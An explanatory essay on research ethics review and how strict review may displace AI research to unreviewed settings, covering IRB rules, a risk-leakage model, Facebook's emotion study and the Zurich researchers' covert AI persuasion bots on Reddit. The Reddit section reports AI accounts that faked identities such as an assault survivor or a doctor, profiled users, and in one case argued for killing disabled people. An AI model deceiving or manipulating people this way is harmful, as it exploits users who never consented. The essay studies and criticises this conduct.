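# Strict research review and the movement of AI research to unreviewed settings

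## Who must have research reviewed, and how strict review can move it

In research review, people with the power to refuse a proposed study examine it before it starts. The American system rests on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Review can end a dangerous or unethical project or make it safer, but it can also prompt the researchers to continue the work where nobody reviews it, which may leave the public no safer than before.

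Suppose a university introduces strict review for risky AI experiments, meaning a prior approval process so slow, so demanding or so likely to end in refusal that it changes what researchers choose to do. One of its laboratories wants to train a language model to find and exploit software flaws, in order to learn which safeguards stop it. The review committee takes five months and then requires a sealed computer network that the laboratory cannot afford. The lead researcher has a job offer from a company that has far more computing power and needs no outside approval for its experiments. If she accepts and runs the experiment there, the total number of hazardous projects is unchanged, even though the university has one fewer. If she drops the idea or finds the money for the sealed network, the policy has done what the university wanted. Whether strict review reduces risk depends on how often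 each of these outcomes occurs and how dangerous the work becomes after a move.

### What an institutional review board does

Most American researchers know review through the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human participants before it starts. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, estimated that the US has about 2,300 boards, most of them at universities, and found that the government inspects few of them. One federal agency aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year.

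*Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the Department of Health and Human Services' version of the main federal regulation, sets out the basic procedure. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The researcher submits a plan, which the board can approve, send back for changes or turn down. Approval requires a majority of the members present. A board that refuses must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher answer. For many studies that carry no more risk than daily life or a routine medical examination, the chair or an experienced member may approve the plan alone, but only the full board can refuse it.

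The board must confirm that the researchers have kept the risks to participants as low as sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that the researchers will select participants fairly, protect their privacy and obtain their informed consent, though the board may waive consent under certain conditions.

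Researchers often complain about this process. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, collected criticisms of its bureaucracy, its inefficiency and, above all, the wide variation in boards' decisions, although they also cited surveys in which people generally saw IRBs as useful and necessary. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Research Ethics*, reported the objection that resources spent on ethics review cannot go into science, so the burden itself needs an ethical justification. These burdens give researchers a motive to take their work elsewhere.

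### Whom the American rules bind

No federal law requires an IRB for all research on people. HHS limits the main regulation, known as the Common Rule, to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that wants federal support must promise in writing to comply, and it must certify that an IRB has approved a study before the study begins, unless the study is exempt or has a waiver. The type of institution makes no difference in principle, so a company that takes a federal grant for a study on people must follow the rule, while a professor whose study is funded by a private donation may not have to. In practice, many universities go further than the law requires and apply the same protections to all their human research, whatever the source of funding.

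Regulators proposed a broader rule in 2015. According to the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, the proposal would have extended the Common Rule to every clinical trial, however it was funded, at any American institution that received federal support for human research, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulated the trial. The final rule does not include this provision. Even the proposal would not have covered companies that took no federal research money.

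The FDA has its own rules for research on medical products, set out in eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981), part of the government's online code of regulations. They apply whoever pays, so a company that tests a new drug or implant on people needs an IRB's approval even for a trial it funds itself. They also cover some foods, additives and electronic products. The rules have force because companies need the FDA's permission. A trial that must be submitted to the agency in advance cannot start without an IRB's approval. For other studies, the agency may disregard data collected without IRB oversight when it decides whether a product can go on sale, but that possibility matters little to a company with no product to submit.

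Together, the two sets of rules leave out a great deal of company research. An AI firm that tests a diagnostic program on patients in order to sell it as a medical device will generally need IRB review. But if the same firm tests whether its chatbot can shift customers' political opinions, and the experiment involves no federal money or regulation, neither set of rules requires the firm to get anyone's approval. State and foreign laws may still apply, since the Common Rule leaves them in force, and the firm may have its own ethics committee. The setting still counts as unreviewed here because no body independent of the researchers and their employer must approve the work.

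### Why much AI research falls outside review even at a university

The experiment with the hacking model would not normally come before the university's IRB either. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. An experiment in which a model attacks test software on a closed network involves no such individual, and neither does designing a new training method or testing how much a model knows about chemistry. A study in which a chatbot argues with volunteers does have human subjects, because intervention includes manipulating people or their environment for research purposes.

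Research on data about people is the borderline case. AI developers train their systems on text and images that people have made, but HHS exempts research on identifiable information if the information is publicly available or if the investigator records it so that nobody can readily tell whom it concerns. SACHRP, the committee that advises the health secretary on human research, concluded in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that, as regulators currently interpret the rules, only a subset of AI studies would require review. SACHRP notes that its opinions are not official policy. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ESR* that boards such as the one at Stanford, where they worked, do not count a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behavior, and that these boards therefore do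 not review most AI research.

A university can tighten its interpretation without waiting for the law to change. The University of Washington has broadened its interpretation of "human subject" to cover some studies in which people might be re-identified from anonymous data, so some AI projects there now need a review that they did not need before. Federal policy may move in the opposite direction. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would expand the exemptions for certain low-risk research and relax the treatment of trivial changes to a study. In October, *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Research on Humans* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026) reported that this was still a statement of intent, with no full text of the new exemptions. If HHS goes ahead and some universities keep their stricter interpretations,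 review requirements will vary more between campuses.

Even when an AI study has participants, the IRB weighs only part of the risk. Under the Common Rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. In an experiment on which chatbot messages best persuade voters, the board can ask whether the volunteers might suffer distress or a loss of privacy, but it is not supposed to ask what a government or a swindler could do with the most persuasive messages. SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the clause as ruling out protection against harms to whole groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. The committee also objected that the rules let a board count the benefits that new knowledge may bring to society but not the corresponding harms.

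SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) notes that many boards consider risks to people outside a study, such as the sexual partner of someone in a vaccine trial, even though the criteria for approval do not mention them. The committee recommended that boards do so when the risk is more than minimal, and it counted the stigma that a study's results might bring on a community as one such risk. But it wanted this duty to be limited. It looked to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to address harms from research on anonymous data, which often falls outside the rules altogether.

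A university worried about dangerous AI capabilities therefore cannot refer them to its IRB under the existing rules. It has to add its own requirement, as Stanford did when it made certain AI grants conditional on a separate ethics review. Such a requirement does not bind companies outside the university.

### Five responses to strict review

A researcher who faces strict review can wait for approval and run the study more or less as planned, redesign it, perhaps with a weaker model or a more secure network, or abandon it. She can also move it to another reviewed setting, such as a university with a quicker or more lenient committee, or to an unreviewed setting, which might be a company, a country with weaker rules or her own home.

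Supporters of review hope it will lead researchers to redesign their projects. Compliance may add little safety if the committee only delays the work. Abandoning a project removes whatever danger it posed, but it also loses the findings, and a study of how models defeat safeguards might have helped other people build better safeguards. Counting only the harm that research could cause makes every abandoned project look like a gain, which can be badly wrong in AI safety.

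Researchers can move to another reviewed setting because boards differ. Stahl and colleagues warned that inconsistency among boards, and among countries, makes "jurisdiction hopping" possible. Switching boards can be difficult for American academics because, as the think tank IFP notes, universities typically tie their investigators to the university's own IRB, while independent boards routinely review industry trials, including those at the same universities. An academic who wants a different board will often need a new employer or a partner who works elsewhere. Moves abroad range from the harmless to what critics call ethics dumping, in which researchers go to a poorer country to run a study that their own country would bar or severely restrict.

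Both kinds of move can count as displacement, which means that research continues in another setting because review made it harder to do in the first. It is difficult to show that review caused a move, since scientists also leave universities for higher pay and better equipment, and in AI some experiments are impossible without that equipment. A researcher who would have left anyway has not been displaced, even if she disliked the review. Suppose that 20 projects a year left a university before a new rule and 30 a year leave after it. If nothing else changed, the rule accounts for ten of the 30. If company salaries also jumped that year, it probably accounts for fewer. Useful evidence would include a departure soon after a committee refused a project, a comparison with similar departments that the rule did not bind, or the researchers' own account of their reasons, though people who dislike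 a rule have some incentive to blame it.

### When strict review lowers risk and when it raises it

A simple model brings these quantities together. Set the expected harm from all the projects in a setting, before strict review begins, at 1, and assume for the moment that every project is equally risky. Review drives out a share *s* of the projects. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, stays, and review cuts the risk of those projects by a proportion *p*, so together they contribute (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). Of the projects that leave, a share *L* continues elsewhere. This is the leakage rate. The relative risk, *k*, is the expected harm of a project in its new setting divided by its expected harm in the old setting before strict review. The projects that continue elsewhere therefore contribute *s* × *L* × *k*, and the risk after review, as a share of the risk before, is

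(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) + *s* × *L* × *k*

Compliance and redesign determine *p*. Abandoned projects are part of *s* but don't leak, so they add nothing to the sum. Moves to reviewed and unreviewed settings both count toward *L*, and *k* is the average relative risk across them. If half of the continuing projects go to a careful hospital where their relative risk is 0.8, and half go to places where it is 3.2, then *k* is 2. But *k* doesn't have to exceed 1, because a company may have better computer security than a university laboratory, although it may also work at a larger scale and tell outsiders less.

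Two sets of invented numbers illustrate how much the result can vary. In the first, review is fairly effective. 20% of projects leave, and those that stay become 30% safer. Half of the projects that leave continue elsewhere at twice their old risk. In the second, review is burdensome but protects hardly anyone. 30% of projects leave, and those that stay become only 5% safer. 80% of the projects that leave continue elsewhere, again at twice their old risk.

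| | Effective review | Burdensome review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects leaving (*s*) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Risk cut in projects that stay (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Leakage rate (*L*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Relative risk (*k*) | 2 | 2 |
| Risk from projects that stay | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| Risk from projects that continue elsewhere | 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48 |
| Total risk after review | 0.76 | 1.145 |
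| Break-even relative risk | 4.4 | about 1.4 |

Effective review lowers total risk by 24% even though a tenth of all the projects end up somewhere more dangerous. Burdensome review raises it by 14.5%. The last row gives the relative risk at which review makes no difference either way. To find it, set the formula equal to 1 and solve for *k*:

*k* = [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)] / (*s* × *L*)

For effective review, the threshold is 0.44 divided by 0.10, or 4.4, so the policy would backfire only if the new settings were more than 4.4 times as dangerous as the university. For burdensome review, the threshold is 0.335 divided by 0.24, or about 1.4, which is not high.

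The numerator of that fraction can never be smaller than *s*, so the break-even value can never be lower than 1/*L*. If half of the departing projects continue, they must become more than twice as dangerous before review can do net harm, even if review achieves nothing for the projects that stay. If moving makes the work no more dangerous, displacement can reduce the benefit of review but cannot make review harmful overall.

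The assumption of equal risk makes review look somewhat more effective than it is. Committees are likely to be strictest with the most dangerous proposals. In that case, *s* should stand for the share of risk that leaves, which may be much larger than the share of projects. If the fifth of projects that leave in the first illustration carried half of the university's risk, the total risk after review would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.85, and the reduction would be 15% instead of 24%.

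These figures apply only to projects that start in settings where review is required. Coverage is the share of a field's total risk that arises in those settings. If universities produced 10% of the risk from AI research, and companies and everyone else produced the other 90%, effective review at every university would cut the field's risk by 2.4% (24% of 10%). Burdensome review would raise it by about 1.5%. Even a university policy that removed every danger on campus and drove no project elsewhere would leave 90% of the field's risk in place.

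## Facebook's emotion experiment: a study outside university review

Social media companies test changes on their own users, and university boards have no say over most of these tests. One test caused an outcry in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* that Facebook had altered what 689,003 people saw to learn whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University when the company ran the test.

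The study took place at Facebook because only Facebook could alter its news feed, not because review had driven the study out of a university. People then debated whether public condemnation would lead companies to keep such experiments private instead of publishing them in scientific journals.

### What Facebook changed and what it measured

Facebook uses a ranking algorithm to choose which friends' posts appear in a user's news feed. From January 11 to 18, 2012, the researchers added a second filter for randomly selected people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive or negative words. The filter withheld positive posts from some users and negative posts from others. Each time a person loaded the feed, each post of that kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the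 person's user ID. An omitted post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear when the person loaded the feed again.

Each version of the experiment needed its own control group because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. Removing 10% of the positive posts from a person's feed shrank the feed by about 4.7%, so Facebook removed a similar share of posts at random from the feeds of the matching control group.

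The researchers counted the emotional words in the participants' own posts, which totaled more than 3 million posts and 122 million words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand than the controls did, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. When people saw fewer negative posts, their negative words fell by about seven per ten thousand and their positive words rose by about six. The largest of these differences was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations. People also wrote slightly less when their feeds had less emotion, with about 3% fewer words from those who saw fewer positive posts.

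A word count is a rough guide to mood, since someone may write more cheerfully to match cheerful friends without feeling any better. A tiny average effect could also hide a larger one on a few vulnerable people, and the only criterion for inclusion that the paper describes is the use of English. The researchers argued that the result was important because of Facebook's scale. They calculated that in early 2013 even their smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across the site, and they suggested that this mattered for public health. That argument makes it harder to dismiss the risk to participants as trivial, although the experiment lasted only a week.

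### Why Cornell's board did not review it

The authors told the journal, *PNAS*, that Cornell's IRB had placed the project outside the university's program for protecting research participants because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Cornell later confirmed this. But Susan Fiske, the paper's editor, gave *The Atlantic* a different account, which Retraction Watch reproduced. She said the authors' revision letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset", which would normally mean that the university's researchers were only analyzing information someone else had already collected. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Kramer alone with performing it and analyzing the data. If the Cornell researchers contributed to the design before January 2012, they helped plan an experiment on people that no university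 board examined before it began.

Even so, Cornell may have had no legal duty to review the study. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who campaigned for an investigation, first believed that Cornell had promised the government it would apply the Common Rule to all its research. He corrected himself in an update to *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), a post on his blog, The Laboratorium, writing that Cornell's latest commitment covered only federally funded research.

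Under this arrangement, research can move outside university review without anyone changing jobs. An academic helps plan a study, a company carries it out on its customers, and the academic helps write up the results. Nothing indicates that Guillory and Hancock worked with Facebook to avoid their IRB, but a researcher who wanted to avoid one could divide the work in the same way.

Some critics wanted *PNAS* to retract the paper. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, left it in place but attached a warning in July 2014. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma explained that the journal's policy required adherence to the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule when collecting the data, and the rule did not bar the authors from using the data. He defended the decision to publish, given the information the editors had, but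 called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and a chance to opt out. The authors had treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which is required to open an account, as informed consent.

### Meyer's prediction and the critics' answer

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer replied to the critics in *Nature* that month, with five co-authors and the support of more than two dozen other ethicists. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* described her piece as a reaction to what some called "vitriolic criticism". She noted that Facebook filters everyone's feed anyway, and that nobody knew whether a happier or a sadder feed was worse for people. Some researchers had suggested that reading about friends' good fortune made users miserable. Meyer argued that if Facebook may expose users to that unknown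 risk every day, it should be free to measure the risk and encouraged to publish what it finds.

She then considered what companies would learn from the outcry. Facebook drew condemnation for this experiment because it had published the results in a journal, while the many tests that it and its competitors kept private drew none. A company that wants to avoid the same treatment can run the same tests and publish nothing, which leaves users facing the same risks while the public learns less about them.

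Meyer thought the critics were being misled by an intuition she later named the A/B illusion. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) summarizes an op-ed in which she and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued that people object to an experiment comparing two practices, A and B, when they would have accepted either practice imposed on everyone without a test. Suppose a platform is choosing between two ways of ranking posts and doesn't know which makes teenagers more anxious. If it guesses, all its teenage users may get the worse one indefinitely. If it tries each on a small group for a week, far fewer teenagers get the worse one, and the company learns which is worse.

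*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies critics' two main complaints as participants having agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and no third party having meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. It makes little difference to people whose feeds are manipulated whether the researcher works for a university or a company. They cannot decline an experiment they have never heard of, and a company that profits from their attention is poorly placed to judge alone what risks they should bear. Grimmelmann wanted informed consent and meaningful oversight for corporate research too, and he asked *PNAS*, the federal office for human research protections, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to take the lead in setting the rules.

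Meyer's prediction does not refute that position. Review would reward secrecy if it applied only to experiments that companies chose to publish, but a rule that also covered unpublished experiments would remove that incentive if someone could enforce it. The A/B argument also depends on real uncertainty about which practice is better, so it gives much less support to a company that removes a protection it already believes in to see how its revenue changes.

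### What Facebook did next

Facebook responded in October 2014 with a new internal review process. Mike Schroepfer, then its chief technology officer, announced that three kinds of research would get enhanced review before they began: studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age; studies of deeply personal matters, such as emotions; and collaborations with academics. Senior researchers and staff from the company's engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would conduct the reviews. This was more scrutiny than the 2012 experiment had received, but the panel answered to Facebook, so the company remained an unreviewed setting in the sense used here.

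Facebook continued to publish experiments on its users. Around the 2020 US presidential election, it worked with outside academics on a set of large experiments that changed what users saw, for example by showing posts in chronological order. *Science* and *Nature* published the first results in 2023. In 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported from the same project that people paid to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the election felt slightly better than a comparison group who left for only one week, by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. These studies had informed consent and outside ethics review, which is good evidence that a huge platform could meet the critics' demands, at least when the company wanted to cooperate.

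The prediction that companies would publish nothing was therefore too strong for Facebook. A weaker prediction, that the company would publish a smaller share of its experiments after 2014, is much harder to test because outsiders do not know how many experiments Facebook ran and kept private.

### What court cases revealed about unpublished research

Lawsuits have since revealed some of what those private files contain. Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025) described court filings about an internal study at Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to the filings, people who took a break from Facebook felt less anxious and less socially pressured, and Meta quietly ended the project. Legal Reader reported a different explanation from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. He said Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects,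 in which people who believe that quitting will make them feel better then report that it has. Meta did not continue, he said, because the pilot failed to overcome them.

Stone's objection to the method is reasonable, since people know whether they have given up Facebook. But a company could publish a flawed pilot and disclose its flaws, and not everyone at Meta thought such findings were worthless. At a trial in Tennessee that began in July 2026, jurors saw a 2022 chat in which Thomas Wynter, a senior user experience researcher, wrote that "deprivation studies show wellbeing gains" from not using the company's products. He acknowledged that he meant Facebook, MLex (2026) reported. Wynter also testified that he believed in Meta's efforts to reduce harmful content, and said he had made a comparison with tobacco companies to shame his manager into giving him more engineers. *Former researcher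 accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears* (Yuan, 2026) reports that another former researcher accused the company of unethically suppressing and interfering with internal research.

*Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* (Kerr, 2026) describes similar accusations in a much larger case. Lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up research that showed Instagram, which it also owns, to be addictive for teenagers. At the opening of a trial in Oakland that August, a lawyer quoted a line from an internal report, "Teens have an addict's narrative about use," To Vima reported. Lawyers choose the most damaging lines from many documents, so these quotations are a poor guide to what Meta's research found overall. They are better evidence that Meta had findings about harm that it had not shared with the public. A child psychologist whom Tennessee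 paid to testify told the jury that seeing some of those studies would have helped him treat patients.

Meyer had predicted secret experiments, whereas most of this evidence concerns findings that Meta kept private. A case at TikTok fits her prediction more closely. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok's safety experiment*, reported that the company had switched off a safety feature for roughly 15 million American users, including minors, to find out whether protecting people would hurt its business. That is more than 20 times the number of people in Facebook's experiment. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, two senators cited an internal TikTok report on one of the minors, a 16-year-old boy. The company had exempted his feed from its measures against "filter bubbles", in which recommendations narrow to a single theme. TikTok reportedly then recommended thousands of videos to him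 on themes such as hopelessness and self-harm, and he died by suicide the following month. One death cannot establish what the experiment caused, but withholding a safeguard from children is plainly more dangerous than hiding some posts containing cheerful words. The public learned of the TikTok experiment only through a leak to the press.

### Whether the 2014 outcry caused the secrecy

None of this establishes that the reaction to the emotion experiment made companies secretive. TikTok had obvious commercial reasons to hide its test regardless of what happened to Facebook. At Meta, the explanations on record point to later events. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because a famous leak had taught him that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent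 it. He cannot have meant the emotion study, which its researchers published themselves. CNBC reporting from March 2026, quoted by Currier, dates a clampdown on Meta's research teams to the period after Frances Haugen, a former employee, became a whistleblower in 2021, seven years after the outcry over the emotion study.

Lawsuits have since added a stronger motive. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in penalties against Meta for misleading the public about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design (Batt, 2026, *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*). A former Facebook executive who testified in both trials said that the company's internal findings seemed to contradict its public statements. Companies could conclude that research on harm creates evidence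 for future plaintiffs, and their safest response may be to do less of it. Documents unsealed in October 2026 indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. If so, some of the research was never done, even privately, while teenagers kept using the product.

These events support Meyer's general reasoning about incentives better than they support her account of this case. Companies seem to hide or avoid research when disclosure could hurt them. Evidence that the 2014 outcry caused Meta's secrecy would be internal messages from that period in which managers cited the outcry as a reason not to publish, or a drop in Meta's publications, but not its competitors', before Haugen's leak.

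### The DETOUR Act

Some members of Congress tried to bring unpublished experiments under review. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first proposed the Deceptive Experiences to Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019. Senator Warner's office (2021) announced a second attempt in December 2021, and the senators tried again in July 2023. The US Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. It covered behavioral or psychological research with interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users", a description that closely fits the 2012 experiment.

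A platform would have needed each participant's express consent to such research. Accepting the terms of service would not have counted as consent, and nobody under 17 could have given it. An independent review board would have had the power to approve, change or reject each study, whether or not it was published. Every 90 days, the company would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of the research and tell the public about any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

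The board's independence was open to doubt because the company would have set it up. Senator Warner's office (2023) called it an "internal Independent Review Board" in a summary. To limit the company's influence, the bill required it to give the FTC the members' names, pay and conflicts of interest, and instructed the FTC to write standards for independence within two years. The definition of research also left a gap, since TikTok could have argued that it designed its experiment to measure the effect on its business, not to alter anyone's emotions. The bill required companies to disclose that research was taking place but not the findings, so Meta could have complied and still kept the results of a study like Mercury to itself.

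American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected that the original bill's vague language would let the FTC second-guess every design decision and, on the broadest reading, make nearly all large websites presumptively illegal. The 2023 version would have directed the FTC to define some permissible conduct, including minor design changes based on tests of consumers' preferences, and protected companies that relied on those definitions in good faith. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Warner introduced it. According to BillTrack50, it went no further and died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

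## The University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. They did not tell these people that they were talking to software or taking part in a study. A Zurich ethics committee had seen the plan in advance and raised objections, but the researchers were free to ignore them. By contrast, no university board reviewed Facebook's emotion experiment before it began. After the Reddit experiment became public, the university promised stricter review.

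### How the AI accounts worked

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that persuade them to reconsider. In an anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team described how it produced its replies. Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. For the third condition, the team fine-tuned a model on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style. The models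 drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another to have been a surrogate mother, while others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments. The model identified a first-person identity claim in 43% and an appeal to personal experience, which no AI could have had, in 65%.

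In the prompt they used to profile posters, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the prompt.

### What 137 deltas measure

The AI comments earned 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. The team's summary reports higher rates: 18% for personalized replies, 17% for generic ones and 9% for those in the forum's style, against about 3% for human replies. Those rates cover only 478 posts. The team had replied to 1,061 by then but excluded more than half because they had since been deleted. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, the exclusion inflated the results. Still, the overall rate of 7.7% is more than double the human rate, so deletions probably don't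 explain the whole advantage.

The gap in persuasiveness between personalized and generic replies is well within the margin of error. Profiling people from their posting history, the most invasive part of the design, therefore brought no detectable gain.

A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. In one discussion in the summary, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. A commenter replied that this would cause resentment among colleagues, and received a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. A person can concede that much and keep the opinion, and the deltas don't show what anyone believed a month later. People also come to this forum to hear counterarguments, so results from it are a poor guide to how easily a bot could persuade someone who hasn't asked for any. And because the team did not assign the invented identities at random, it could not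 separate their effect on the deltas from the effect of its arguments.

### Why the ethics committee did not stop it

The researchers applied to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Their project had four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

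The team told nobody in advance and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but it wrote in its summary that the committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that such committees' recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The review was therefore not strict in the sense used here, because the researchers could proceed whatever the committee thought. The forum's moderators later complained that the team had added personalization without returning to the committee.

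Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university also disclaimed responsibility on the grounds that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterward, and that no Zurich researcher or student was working on the project when it ran. If that is right, the study left the university between the committee's advice and the first AI comment. That resembles displacement, but there is little reason to think review caused it. The researcher could have ignored the committee's advice without leaving, and the university did not say why the researcher left.

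The departure made it harder to hold anyone to account. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study, and that she would have to find out before deciding whom to investigate.

### The complaint, the legal threat and the withheld paper

The team wrote to the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after collecting its data. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asked it to prevent publication, and told the forum's members on April 26. The university declined to block the paper. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quoted its reply, in which the university called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. The moderators said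 that the principal investigator had received a formal warning.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit also banned the accounts. The researchers, who had kept their names secret, then apologized, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university said its ethics committee intended to adopt a stricter process and to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

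As of late 2026, neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced any outcome of the internal investigation or the legal demands. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI-generated comments, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study them. The two researchers treated their work as exempt from ethics review because software had written the comments.

### The moderators' case and the researchers' defense

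In a statement quoted in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), the researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, because studies with consent cannot capture how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, as they would be if a malicious actor were running the bots. They also called their volume of comments negligible, at about 10 to 15 a day on a forum that receives 7,000 posts, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

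That check was not very reassuring. The researchers maintained that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a magazine article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder reported that one of the accounts had argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

The moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked, and that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment without permission. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated because he had valued the forum as a "safe human place". He still thought the researchers meant well and were right about the danger. The harm he described is partly to the forum itself. If members begin to suspect that any stranger who shares a painful experience may be a bot, that harms honest members too, including those who never encountered one of the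 accounts. A committee that adds up the risks to individual participants can easily miss this harm.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said a committee may waive consent if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She thought the team also needed the moderators' permission, just as researchers need permission from a school's administration to work there. She thought an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admitted that she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

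The researchers' argument, like Meyer's defense of Facebook, is stronger because others would run the same manipulation and publish nothing. The philosopher Carissa Véliz drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with companies. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, she argued that academics should hold themselves to higher standards when so many people criticize technology firms for ignoring users' autonomy.

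The experiment produced some evidence about malicious bots, though it was less alarming than the team's summary suggested. The team stressed that no forum member had ever said they suspected AI had written the comments. It did not mention that 21 of its first 34 accounts had been shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment.

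### OpenAI's tests on a copy of the forum

The moderators pointed to OpenAI as proof that researchers could study persuasion without deceiving anyone. OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train its models on the site's content, and in early 2025 TechCrunch reported that the company had used posts from r/ChangeMyView to test how persuasive its models were. The moderators, quoted by Retraction Watch, said OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy of the forum and did not experiment on people without their consent.

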